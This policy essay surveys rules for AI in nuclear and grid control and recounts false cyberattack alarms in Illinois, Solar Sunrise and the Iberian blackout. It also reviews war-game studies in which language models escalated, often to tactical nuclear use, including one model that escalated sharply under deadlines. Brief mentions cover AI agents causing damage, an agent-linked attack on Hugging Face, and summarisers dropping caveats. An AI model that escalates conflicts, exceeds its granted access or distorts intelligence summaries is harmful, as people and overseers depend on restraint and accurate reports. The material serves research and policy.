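In September 2024, the United States, Britain and Canada published joint principles for using AI safely and securely in nuclear plants, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The principles add no legal duties. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects owners to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and to justify their designs in a written safety case. The law therefore doesn't forbid AI in a protection system, but an owner would have to explain why a program that engineers can't fully analyse was better than a simple circuit. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission makes technical standards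 binding through each plant's licence.

### Nuclear rules under revision

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to finish revising its regulations by 23 November 2026. The NRC's June proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would keep the cybersecurity rule for existing plants. It would remove about 19% of the security measures in the main guide and let owners count good practices they already use. Applicants for new reactors could choose an alternative rule that sets stricter protection where a cyberattack could do more harm.

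The proposal would also abolish the separate procedure for reporting cyber incidents, so owners would report them under the general safety and security rules. Nobody has ever filed a report under the separate procedure, and owners have used the general rules instead, so the change may make little difference in practice. However, similar incidents at several plants would be harder to spot if each owner reported them under a different heading.

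The NRC expects the whole proposal, which also covers guards and drug testing, to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the proposal would let plant owners dramatically weaken their defences against terrorists. This criticism applies more clearly to guards and exercises than to the separation of computers, which the proposal leaves largely intact. No final version had appeared by early December.

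In July, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission separately proposed updating the requirements for almost every stage of a plant's life (*NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades*, 2026). The proposal would amend the part of the regulations that contains the rules on separating protection from control and on licensed operators, so those rules will need checking again when the final text appears.

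More flexible rules also depend on experienced reviewers, because an owner who can choose how to meet a safety goal may propose something the NRC has never assessed, such as a neural network. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced" people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

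### Certified operators and automatic control on the grid

NERC's reliability standards are legally binding in the United States once FERC, the federal energy regulator, approves them. One standard requires companies that direct the bulk power system in real time to have NERC-certified operators on duty. But it doesn't specify which decisions the operators must make themselves, so it allows the automatic output adjustments and low-frequency relays that grids already use.

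NERC regulates one kind of automatic control, the remedial action scheme, much more closely. Such a scheme detects a condition engineers have defined in advance, such as the loss of a particular power line, and responds, for example by disconnecting a power station. The regional reliability coordinator must review a scheme before its owner can use it or change how it works. Planners must then check at least every five years that it doesn't interfere with other schemes or protective equipment.

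That check deals directly with programs that work correctly on their own but fail when they run together. It would be hard to apply to a learned program that chooses its own response, because engineers could not list every action in advance. An owner could still limit the program to a few approved actions, which planners could test in every combination.

NERC's security standards determine how carefully companies must protect the computers that run the grid. They cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A trading program that sells power its owner doesn't have could fall outside the standards, because it would usually cause trouble only when delivery was due, perhaps hours later.

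The requirements also depend on size. A control centre that balances at least 3,000 megawatts of generation is in the highest category. The middle category includes single power stations of 1,500 megawatts or more and control centres that operate that much generation for power station owners. Most smaller sites on the bulk system are "low-impact" and have far fewer duties. Since April 2026, they have also had to be able to detect and cut off suppliers' remote access. This requirement is a sensible response to weaknesses like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse.

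Solar, wind and battery sites below about 20 megawatts are generally outside NERC's standards. A hundred 15-megawatt batteries could therefore total 1,500 megawatts without any owner having to register. Federal law also excludes local distribution networks, which supply most homes, from the standards.

The security standards mainly prevent intruders from changing a program. They don't require anyone to show that the program makes good decisions when nobody has tampered with it. *AI in the Control Room*, an article by the training company HSI, points out that the standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. An owner who must record and test every software change would struggle to do so with a model that changes itself.

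In a white paper on AI in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarises, NERC notes both the rapid growth of research and products and the increasing complexity of the grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a way to improve forecasts and give operators recommendations during critical moments. Neither paper creates a legal limit. If ERCOT moved from advice to automatic control, the main legal constraints would still come from the general reliability standards.

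### Europe's AI Act and advice from security agencies

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property.

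The makers of such systems will have to assess risks, test accuracy and robustness, keep logs, and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. These duties were to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will mostly be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

The act's explanatory text describes safety components in critical infrastructure more narrowly than the legal definition does. It says they are systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. An AI program that warns of dangerous pressure would therefore be high-risk, but one that runs the pumps might not be, because the waterworks couldn't operate without it. Because the explanation and the definition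 differ, regulators or courts will have to settle such cases.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies advise owners to keep people responsible for safety decisions and not to leave them to large language models. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network to designs that give an AI system permanent access to it. Sending data out would preserve much of the protection of a data diode without requiring one.

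In further guidance in 2026, the agencies recommend starting AI agents on low-risk tasks, giving each agent only the access it needs and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. OpenAI's agents could have done less damage under such limits. But an owner who ignores the advice breaks no law unless another rule requires the same precaution.

### Bidding software, chargers and data centres

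The table sorts the main instruments by legal force and by their status in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on reactor protection and licensed operators | Binding | In force, revision pending |
| NRC policy on common software faults | Policy that reviewers apply to licence applications | In use |
| US nuclear cybersecurity rule | Binding | In force, changes proposed |
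| NRC's AI levels and the joint principles with Britain and Canada | Advisory | Published |
| NERC standards on operators, automatic schemes and security | Binding | In force |
| NERC and ERCOT papers on AI | Advisory | Published |
| EU AI Act duties for safety components | Binding | Due 2 December 2027 |
| EU rules on algorithmic energy trading | Binding | In force |
| Multinational guidance on AI in OT and on AI agents | Advisory | Published |
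| Britain's random delay for car chargers | Binding | In force |
| Texas ride-through rule for large computing sites | Binding | In force, many existing sites exempt |
| NERC and PJM proposals for large loads | Binding if approved | Pending |

Bidding software is the most regulated of the three cases, but mainly as a trading tool. Since 2024, EU rules have required energy companies that use trading algorithms to set limits on them, prevent mistaken orders and notify the regulator. A company could obey these rules and still sell at the same moment as all its competitors. American law forbids market manipulation, but the regulator must show intent or recklessness. That would be difficult if a program had found a harmful trade by itself, without its owner's knowledge.

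Applying NERC's thresholds to Australia's batteries shows how the security standards can fail to cover shared software. The 14 batteries that use Tesla's bidding program average about 164 megawatts. In the United States, each site would probably be classed as low-impact, even though their total of 2,300 megawatts is well above the 1,500-megawatt threshold for the middle category. The total would count only if one company operated the batteries from one control centre, and supplying the bidding program might not count as operating them.

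NERC's standards don't cover the local networks that car chargers connect to, although about 214,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each can together draw 1,500 megawatts. The company that controls the chargers may own no electrical equipment. Europe's AI Act would probably not help either, since software that schedules charging for cheap hours is not normally a safety component. Britain requires a random delay in charging, and its Energy Act 2023 also allows the government to license companies that control customers' appliances remotely. A licence could make such a company responsible for the combined effect of all the appliances it controls.

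The new rules for large loads such as data centres mainly concern what happens during a grid fault, and do not cover every way software could change demand. If a company stopped thousands of AI agents at once while the grid's voltage was normal, the drop in demand would probably not break the Texas ride-through rule. The AI Act covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, such as a program that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, but it would not usually cover a program that schedules computing work.

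Regulators could cover all three by extending the kind of review NERC requires for remedial action schemes. The review would apply to any program, or group of identical programs, that can change more than a set number of megawatts within a few minutes, regardless of who owns the equipment. Suppliers would have to disclose how much power depends on each version of their software. The main difficulty is that a supplier may update its program every week, while a grid study can take months. Fixed limits on how fast the equipment can change its output would be easier to review, since they would stay the same when the software changed.

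## Civilian failures taken for attacks: the Illinois water pump of 2011

In November 2011, a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that an intruder in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system and burned out a pump. Federal investigators found no intrusion. The login from Russia belonged to a contractor on holiday, and the pump had failed by itself. Such mistakes can lead to physical harm even if every firewall and interlock works, because officials who think another country has attacked them may order a strike in return.

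### How a holiday login became a Russian attack

The Curran-Gardner Public Water District, near Springfield, monitored and controlled its equipment with software that Jim Mimlitz's company had helped set up. In June 2011, someone at the utility phoned Mimlitz and asked him to look at some charts on the system. He was in Russia with his family and logged in from there without mentioning where he was. He later told Zetter that he had changed nothing and switched nothing on or off (*Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report*, 2011).

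Five months later, a pump failed. On 8 November, a computer repairman found the Russian internet address in the system's log, with Mimlitz's username beside it. The utility told the Environmental Protection Agency as a precaution, and the information reached the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center, where state police work with federal agencies. Two days later, the centre circulated a report alleging that someone in Russia had switched the control system on and off until the pump burned out.

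At each step, someone could have made a simple check:

| Step | Mistake | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| The repairman and the utility read the log | They found a foreign address suspicious | Phone the contractor whose username appeared beside it |
| The centre explains the broken pump | It blamed a login from five months earlier | Look in the log for signs that anyone had switched the system on and off |
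| The centre explains recent trouble with remote access | It suspected the same intruder | Ask who had modified the old computer |
| The centre circulates its report | It presented a guess as a finding | Get a second office to review the evidence |
| A recipient tells reporters | They described the attack as real | Wait for investigators to visit the utility |

Nobody accepted responsibility for the report. A spokeswoman for the state police told Zetter that several agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), had compiled it. A DHS official replied that the report came from Illinois, and that a federal report would have needed approval from six offices. Dark Reading's *DHS, FBI Dispute Illinois Water Hack* quotes federal officials calling the centre's findings "initial raw reporting". Joe Weiss, the security consultant who had publicised the report, complained that nobody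 had labelled it preliminary.

ICS-CERT, the federal emergency team for industrial control systems, learned of the report on 16 November. It examined a log file and found nothing to support the claim, then sent investigators to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more data. ICS-CERT published its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) on 23 November, 13 days after the false report. The team and the FBI found no intrusion, no stolen password and no malicious traffic from Russia. They were still analysing why the pump had failed, although Mimlitz said the logs pointed to an electrical or mechanical fault. The utility's customers had not noticed anything.

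A careful reading of the log that started the false alarm, and a conversation with Mimlitz, the person named in it, helped to end the alarm. Mimlitz told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up quickly if investigators had called him.

The White House had said in May 2011 that it might answer a serious cyberattack with military force. But a broken pump was a weak justification for force, and accounts of the case describe no preparations to retaliate against Russia.

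Remote logins are still routine at water utilities. Fortune (2026) explains that they let a small staff check a distant tank, or a supplier diagnose equipment without travelling to the site. Real attacks have also become more common. Greenberg (2026) reports in *A Leaked Memo Ties Cyberattacks on Minnesota Water Utilities to Iran* that a July 2026 industry memo attributed dozens of such attacks to Iran, which the United States had been fighting since February. A utility that found a strange login that month had better reason than Curran-Gardner to suspect an attack, and might have dismissed an innocent explanation more quickly.

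### Solar Sunrise: a real intrusion, but not from Iraq

In February 1998, American officials detected an intrusion but suspected the wrong culprit. Someone had broken into at least 11 unclassified military computer systems through a known flaw in their operating system. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. The United States was then sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf because Iraq had refused to let weapons inspectors into some sites.

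The intrusions pointed to Iraq because they coincided with the deployment and some of the traffic passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. The National Security Archive (2023), which has published documents from the case, describes Emirnet as one of the only internet gateways into Iraq. The intruders had reached logistics and administrative systems that the military needed to move its forces. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memo dated 18 February, says that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department.

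After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in California and an older Israeli teenager who had guided them. The intruders had passed through computers in several places, which hid their location, and investigators needed court orders or the owners' consent to trace them. Harvard University handed over records, and one private computer owner voluntarily kept logs that the machine would normally have deleted.

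Officials did not treat their suspicion as proof. Near the end of the investigation, they said they had no evidence that the intruders were trying to disrupt the deployment, according to Democracy Now!'s *Hackers Mount Electronic Assault on U.S. Military Computer Systems* (1998). They also had time to investigate, because the intruders had not shut down any military equipment.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

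On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after 12:30 p.m. Spain lost 15 gigawatts of generation in five seconds, about 60% of what it was using. Within hours, Juan Manuel Moreno, the president of Andalusia, said that everything pointed to a cyberattack. According to Finch (2025), in *‘A blackout of this magnitude can only be caused by a cyberattack’*, he based this on data from the region's own cybersecurity centre and had no support from national agencies.

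Other officials disagreed that day. A Portuguese minister, Manuel Castro Almeida, called an attack possible but unconfirmed in Lusa's *Minister acknowledges international brownout may be cyber attack* (2025). He knew little at that point and wrongly thought the failure had reached Germany. His prime minister saw no indication of an attack, according to Adnkronos' *Portuguese Prime Minister, 'no indication of cyber-attack'* (2025). António Costa, the president of the European Council, saw none either, according to RTÉ's *EU chief says 'at this point no indications' Spain blackout is cyberattack* (2025).

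The next day, the head of operations at Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said the company's preliminary analysis ruled out a cybersecurity incident at its control centre (Clark and Weise, 2025, *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*). Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez still refused to exclude any hypothesis, arguing that the government had to make its own analysis (Government of Spain, 2025, *Pedro Sánchez*). This was sensible, because the operator had an interest in the answer and attackers could have entered through another company.

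A judge also opened a terrorism investigation that day. In the order, the Audiencia Nacional (2025), Spain's national high court, cited an official study that described a 2016 cyberattack in Ukraine as having left millions of people without power. The attack actually cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Exaggerating a past attack in this way can make another seem more likely.

The official inquiry took 49 days. Its committee included the head of the military's cyber command and a senior official from the intelligence service's cybersecurity centre, so it probably had the expertise to recognise signs of an attack. More than 75 people examined the grid operator, regional control centres and power stations. In June, the Government of Spain (2025) announced that investigators had found security weaknesses but no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the blackout.

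The inquiry traced the blackout to rising voltage. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten power stations to help control voltage. One became unavailable the evening before the blackout, and the operator did not replace it for the middle of the day. Other stations did not control voltage as the rules required. Shortly after noon, the grid began to oscillate. The operator's countermeasures reduced the oscillations but raised the voltage. From 12:32, power stations disconnected to protect themselves, some of them apparently when they should have stayed connected. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and triggered the next, until the grid collapsed at 12:33:30.

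A European expert panel came to a similar conclusion in March 2026. Damian Cortinas, president of the grid operators' association that commissioned the panel, told Euronews (2026) that there was "no single cause".

Moreno's claim had lost most of its support within a day, but the legal suspicion lasted eight and a half months. The judge closed the case in January 2026 after finding no sign of computer terrorism, according to Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026). Spain could wait because it was not in a military crisis and had no obvious enemy to strike.

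### Why defenders assume the worst

Officials judge the same evidence differently in peacetime and in a crisis, and to some extent they are right to. The odds of an attack after seeing some evidence are

odds before × P(evidence if attack) / P(evidence if ordinary failure)

Suppose, using invented figures, that ordinary pump failures outnumber sabotage by 1,000 to 1, and that investigators find a foreign login after every act of sabotage but also after 1% of ordinary failures. The login is 100 times as likely after sabotage as after an ordinary failure, so finding one raises the odds of sabotage from 1 to 1,000 to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If a crisis makes officials think that ordinary failures outnumber sabotage by only 50 to 1, the same login gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of sabotage, or about 67%.

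They must also decide how certain to be before they act. If a mistaken response would do harm W, and failing to respond to a real attack would do harm D, acting does less expected harm when the probability of an attack exceeds

W / (W + D)

A leader who thinks hesitation would be nine times as bad as a mistake would act if the probability of an attack were just over 10%. Hesitation seems especially bad to a military that fears losing its weapons or communications in the next few minutes.

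The political scientist Ben Buchanan explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) why computer intrusions encourage such fears. States break into one another's networks to learn what their rivals are planning, sometimes for purely defensive reasons. If they want to be able to disrupt a network during a war, they also need to enter it long before the war starts. A government that finds an intruder often can't tell spying from preparation for an attack, because both may use the same access. It may assume the worst and break into the rival's networks, which gives the rival the same reason for alarm.

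In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, studied systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect missiles with either kind of warhead. In a conventional war, an enemy might attack the satellites only to get its conventional missiles past American defences, but American leaders might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton calls this inadvertent escalation, because the attacker does not expect the other side to see the action as so threatening.

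Systems with both civilian and military uses create a similar problem. American bases buy most of their electricity from the civilian grid, so a faulty program at a utility could cut power to a base or a communications site. Backup generators would normally keep the most important equipment running. But if some failed too, commanders would have less information just as the blackout gave them more reason to suspect an attack.

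### States have usually shown restraint

Governments have rarely answered cyberattacks with military force, even when the attacks were real. After the American and Israeli Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges, Iran responded mainly with cyberattacks. The United States imposed sanctions on North Korea for its 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and American forces attacked Iranian computers instead.

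Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted publicly known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found incidents in only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and most did little damage. The public may also be more cautious about retaliating for a cyberattack than for other attacks. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) asked Americans about hypothetical attacks with similar effects, and respondents were less willing to support a military response if the attacker had used computers.

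One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the hacking did not start the violence.

This record makes it unlikely that one broken pump or disrupted port would start a war. It is less reassuring about a blackout that kills many people during a crisis, because it includes no such event. Survey respondents also don't face the pressure of deciding whether an enemy's missiles are about to arrive.

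### What AI agents would change

Investigators cleared up the Illinois case by talking to the person who had logged in. If an AI agent had logged in instead, they would have needed to find its owner, who might not have known what it had done. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the July 2026 attack four days before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. An agent can also run on rented computers in a third country, which may lead investigators to suspect the wrong government, as Emirnet did.

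Agents could also cause many more suspicious events. Suppose analysts see 10,000 harmless anomalies a year and mistake one in 100,000 for a foreign attack (the figures are invented). The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is about 10%. With ten times as many anomalies, it rises to about 63%, even if the analysts examine each one just as carefully.

Agents can act faster than people can investigate. If a group of agents probed utilities in several states within an hour, it could look like a coordinated attack, even if they were all looking for the same public statistics. Their owner could clear up the confusion quickly if each agent carried a verifiable identity and a contact number.

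AI could also help investigators. A program that read the Curran-Gardner log could have pointed out the contractor's username and the five-month gap within seconds. But a program that summarises incidents for commanders could leave out the word "preliminary" or treat ten news stories based on one leaked report as ten separate confirmations. Commanders who receive only the summary would not see the mistake.

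### Language models in war games

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they advise or play national leaders in a crisis. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model play all eight countries in an imaginary world. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from peaceful negotiation to a nuclear attack. Each game began either in a neutral situation, with an invasion, or with a cyberattack.

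All five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. They often built up their armed forces in response to one another. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*Human vs. Machine*, another 2024 experiment by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared OpenAI's models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models' choices depended on how the researchers set up the simulation.

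Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced its intentions and then chose an action, which didn't have to match them. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited war. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made a major concession, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

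Two of Payne's results are relevant to failures misread as attacks. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. A commander who fears an imminent attack would also face a deadline. In most games, the simulation represented accidents by making at least one action more severe than the model had chosen.

However, 21 games with three models are too few to give a reliable rate for other models or crises. Payne gave the models a list of actions that included nuclear strikes, and no real people could die. The models also made the final decisions, while in reality a president or general could reject their advice. Newer models have replaced all three.

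Neither Payne nor Rivera and colleagues tested whether a model would mistake a civilian failure for an attack. The 2024 games that began with a cyberattack presented the attack to the players as a fact. A more relevant test would give a model the evidence from Illinois and see whether it recommended phoning the contractor or attributing the failure to Russia.

### How much of a military response is automatic?

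The Phalanx gun on warships and the Patriot air-defence system have automatic modes that fire without a person approving each shot, because incoming missiles leave so little time. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. A false signal can lead to deaths within seconds, but these systems react to objects in the air, not to power cuts.

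As far as governments have disclosed, people still decide whether to attack another country. The American military and NATO use Maven, a system that applies AI to images and other data to suggest possible targets, but commanders decide whether to strike. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that people would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Outsiders can't verify these promises, and the promises don't prevent AI from shaping the advice leaders receive.

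Human judgement has stopped a dangerous false alarm before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few, and reported a malfunction. The system had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov had no proof of this, and another officer might not have doubted the warning.

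Independent evidence is a stronger safeguard. Commanders can check a satellite warning against ground radar, just as ICS-CERT checked the Illinois report against the utility's logs. But investigators needed 13 days to correct the Illinois report and three weeks to find the intruders in Solar Sunrise, while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Waiting is safer for a country whose forces could still respond after an attack, because its leaders don't have to decide before they know what happened.

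### Hotlines and the US–China channel

A hotline lets one government ask another about an incident before deciding how to respond, though the other government may not answer truthfully. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the communications link between their nuclear risk centres for serious cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election.

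The United States and China took a similar step for AI after President Trump met Xi in September 2026. On 25 September, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a broader "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported that China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

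The channel will help only if both governments use it during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may also give a wrong answer in good faith. If China asked whether American agents had attacked one of its utilities, officials in Washington might say no because the company that owned the agents had not discovered the attack. To answer reliably, they would need a duty officer at each major AI company who could search its agents' records within minutes and stop the agents if necessary.
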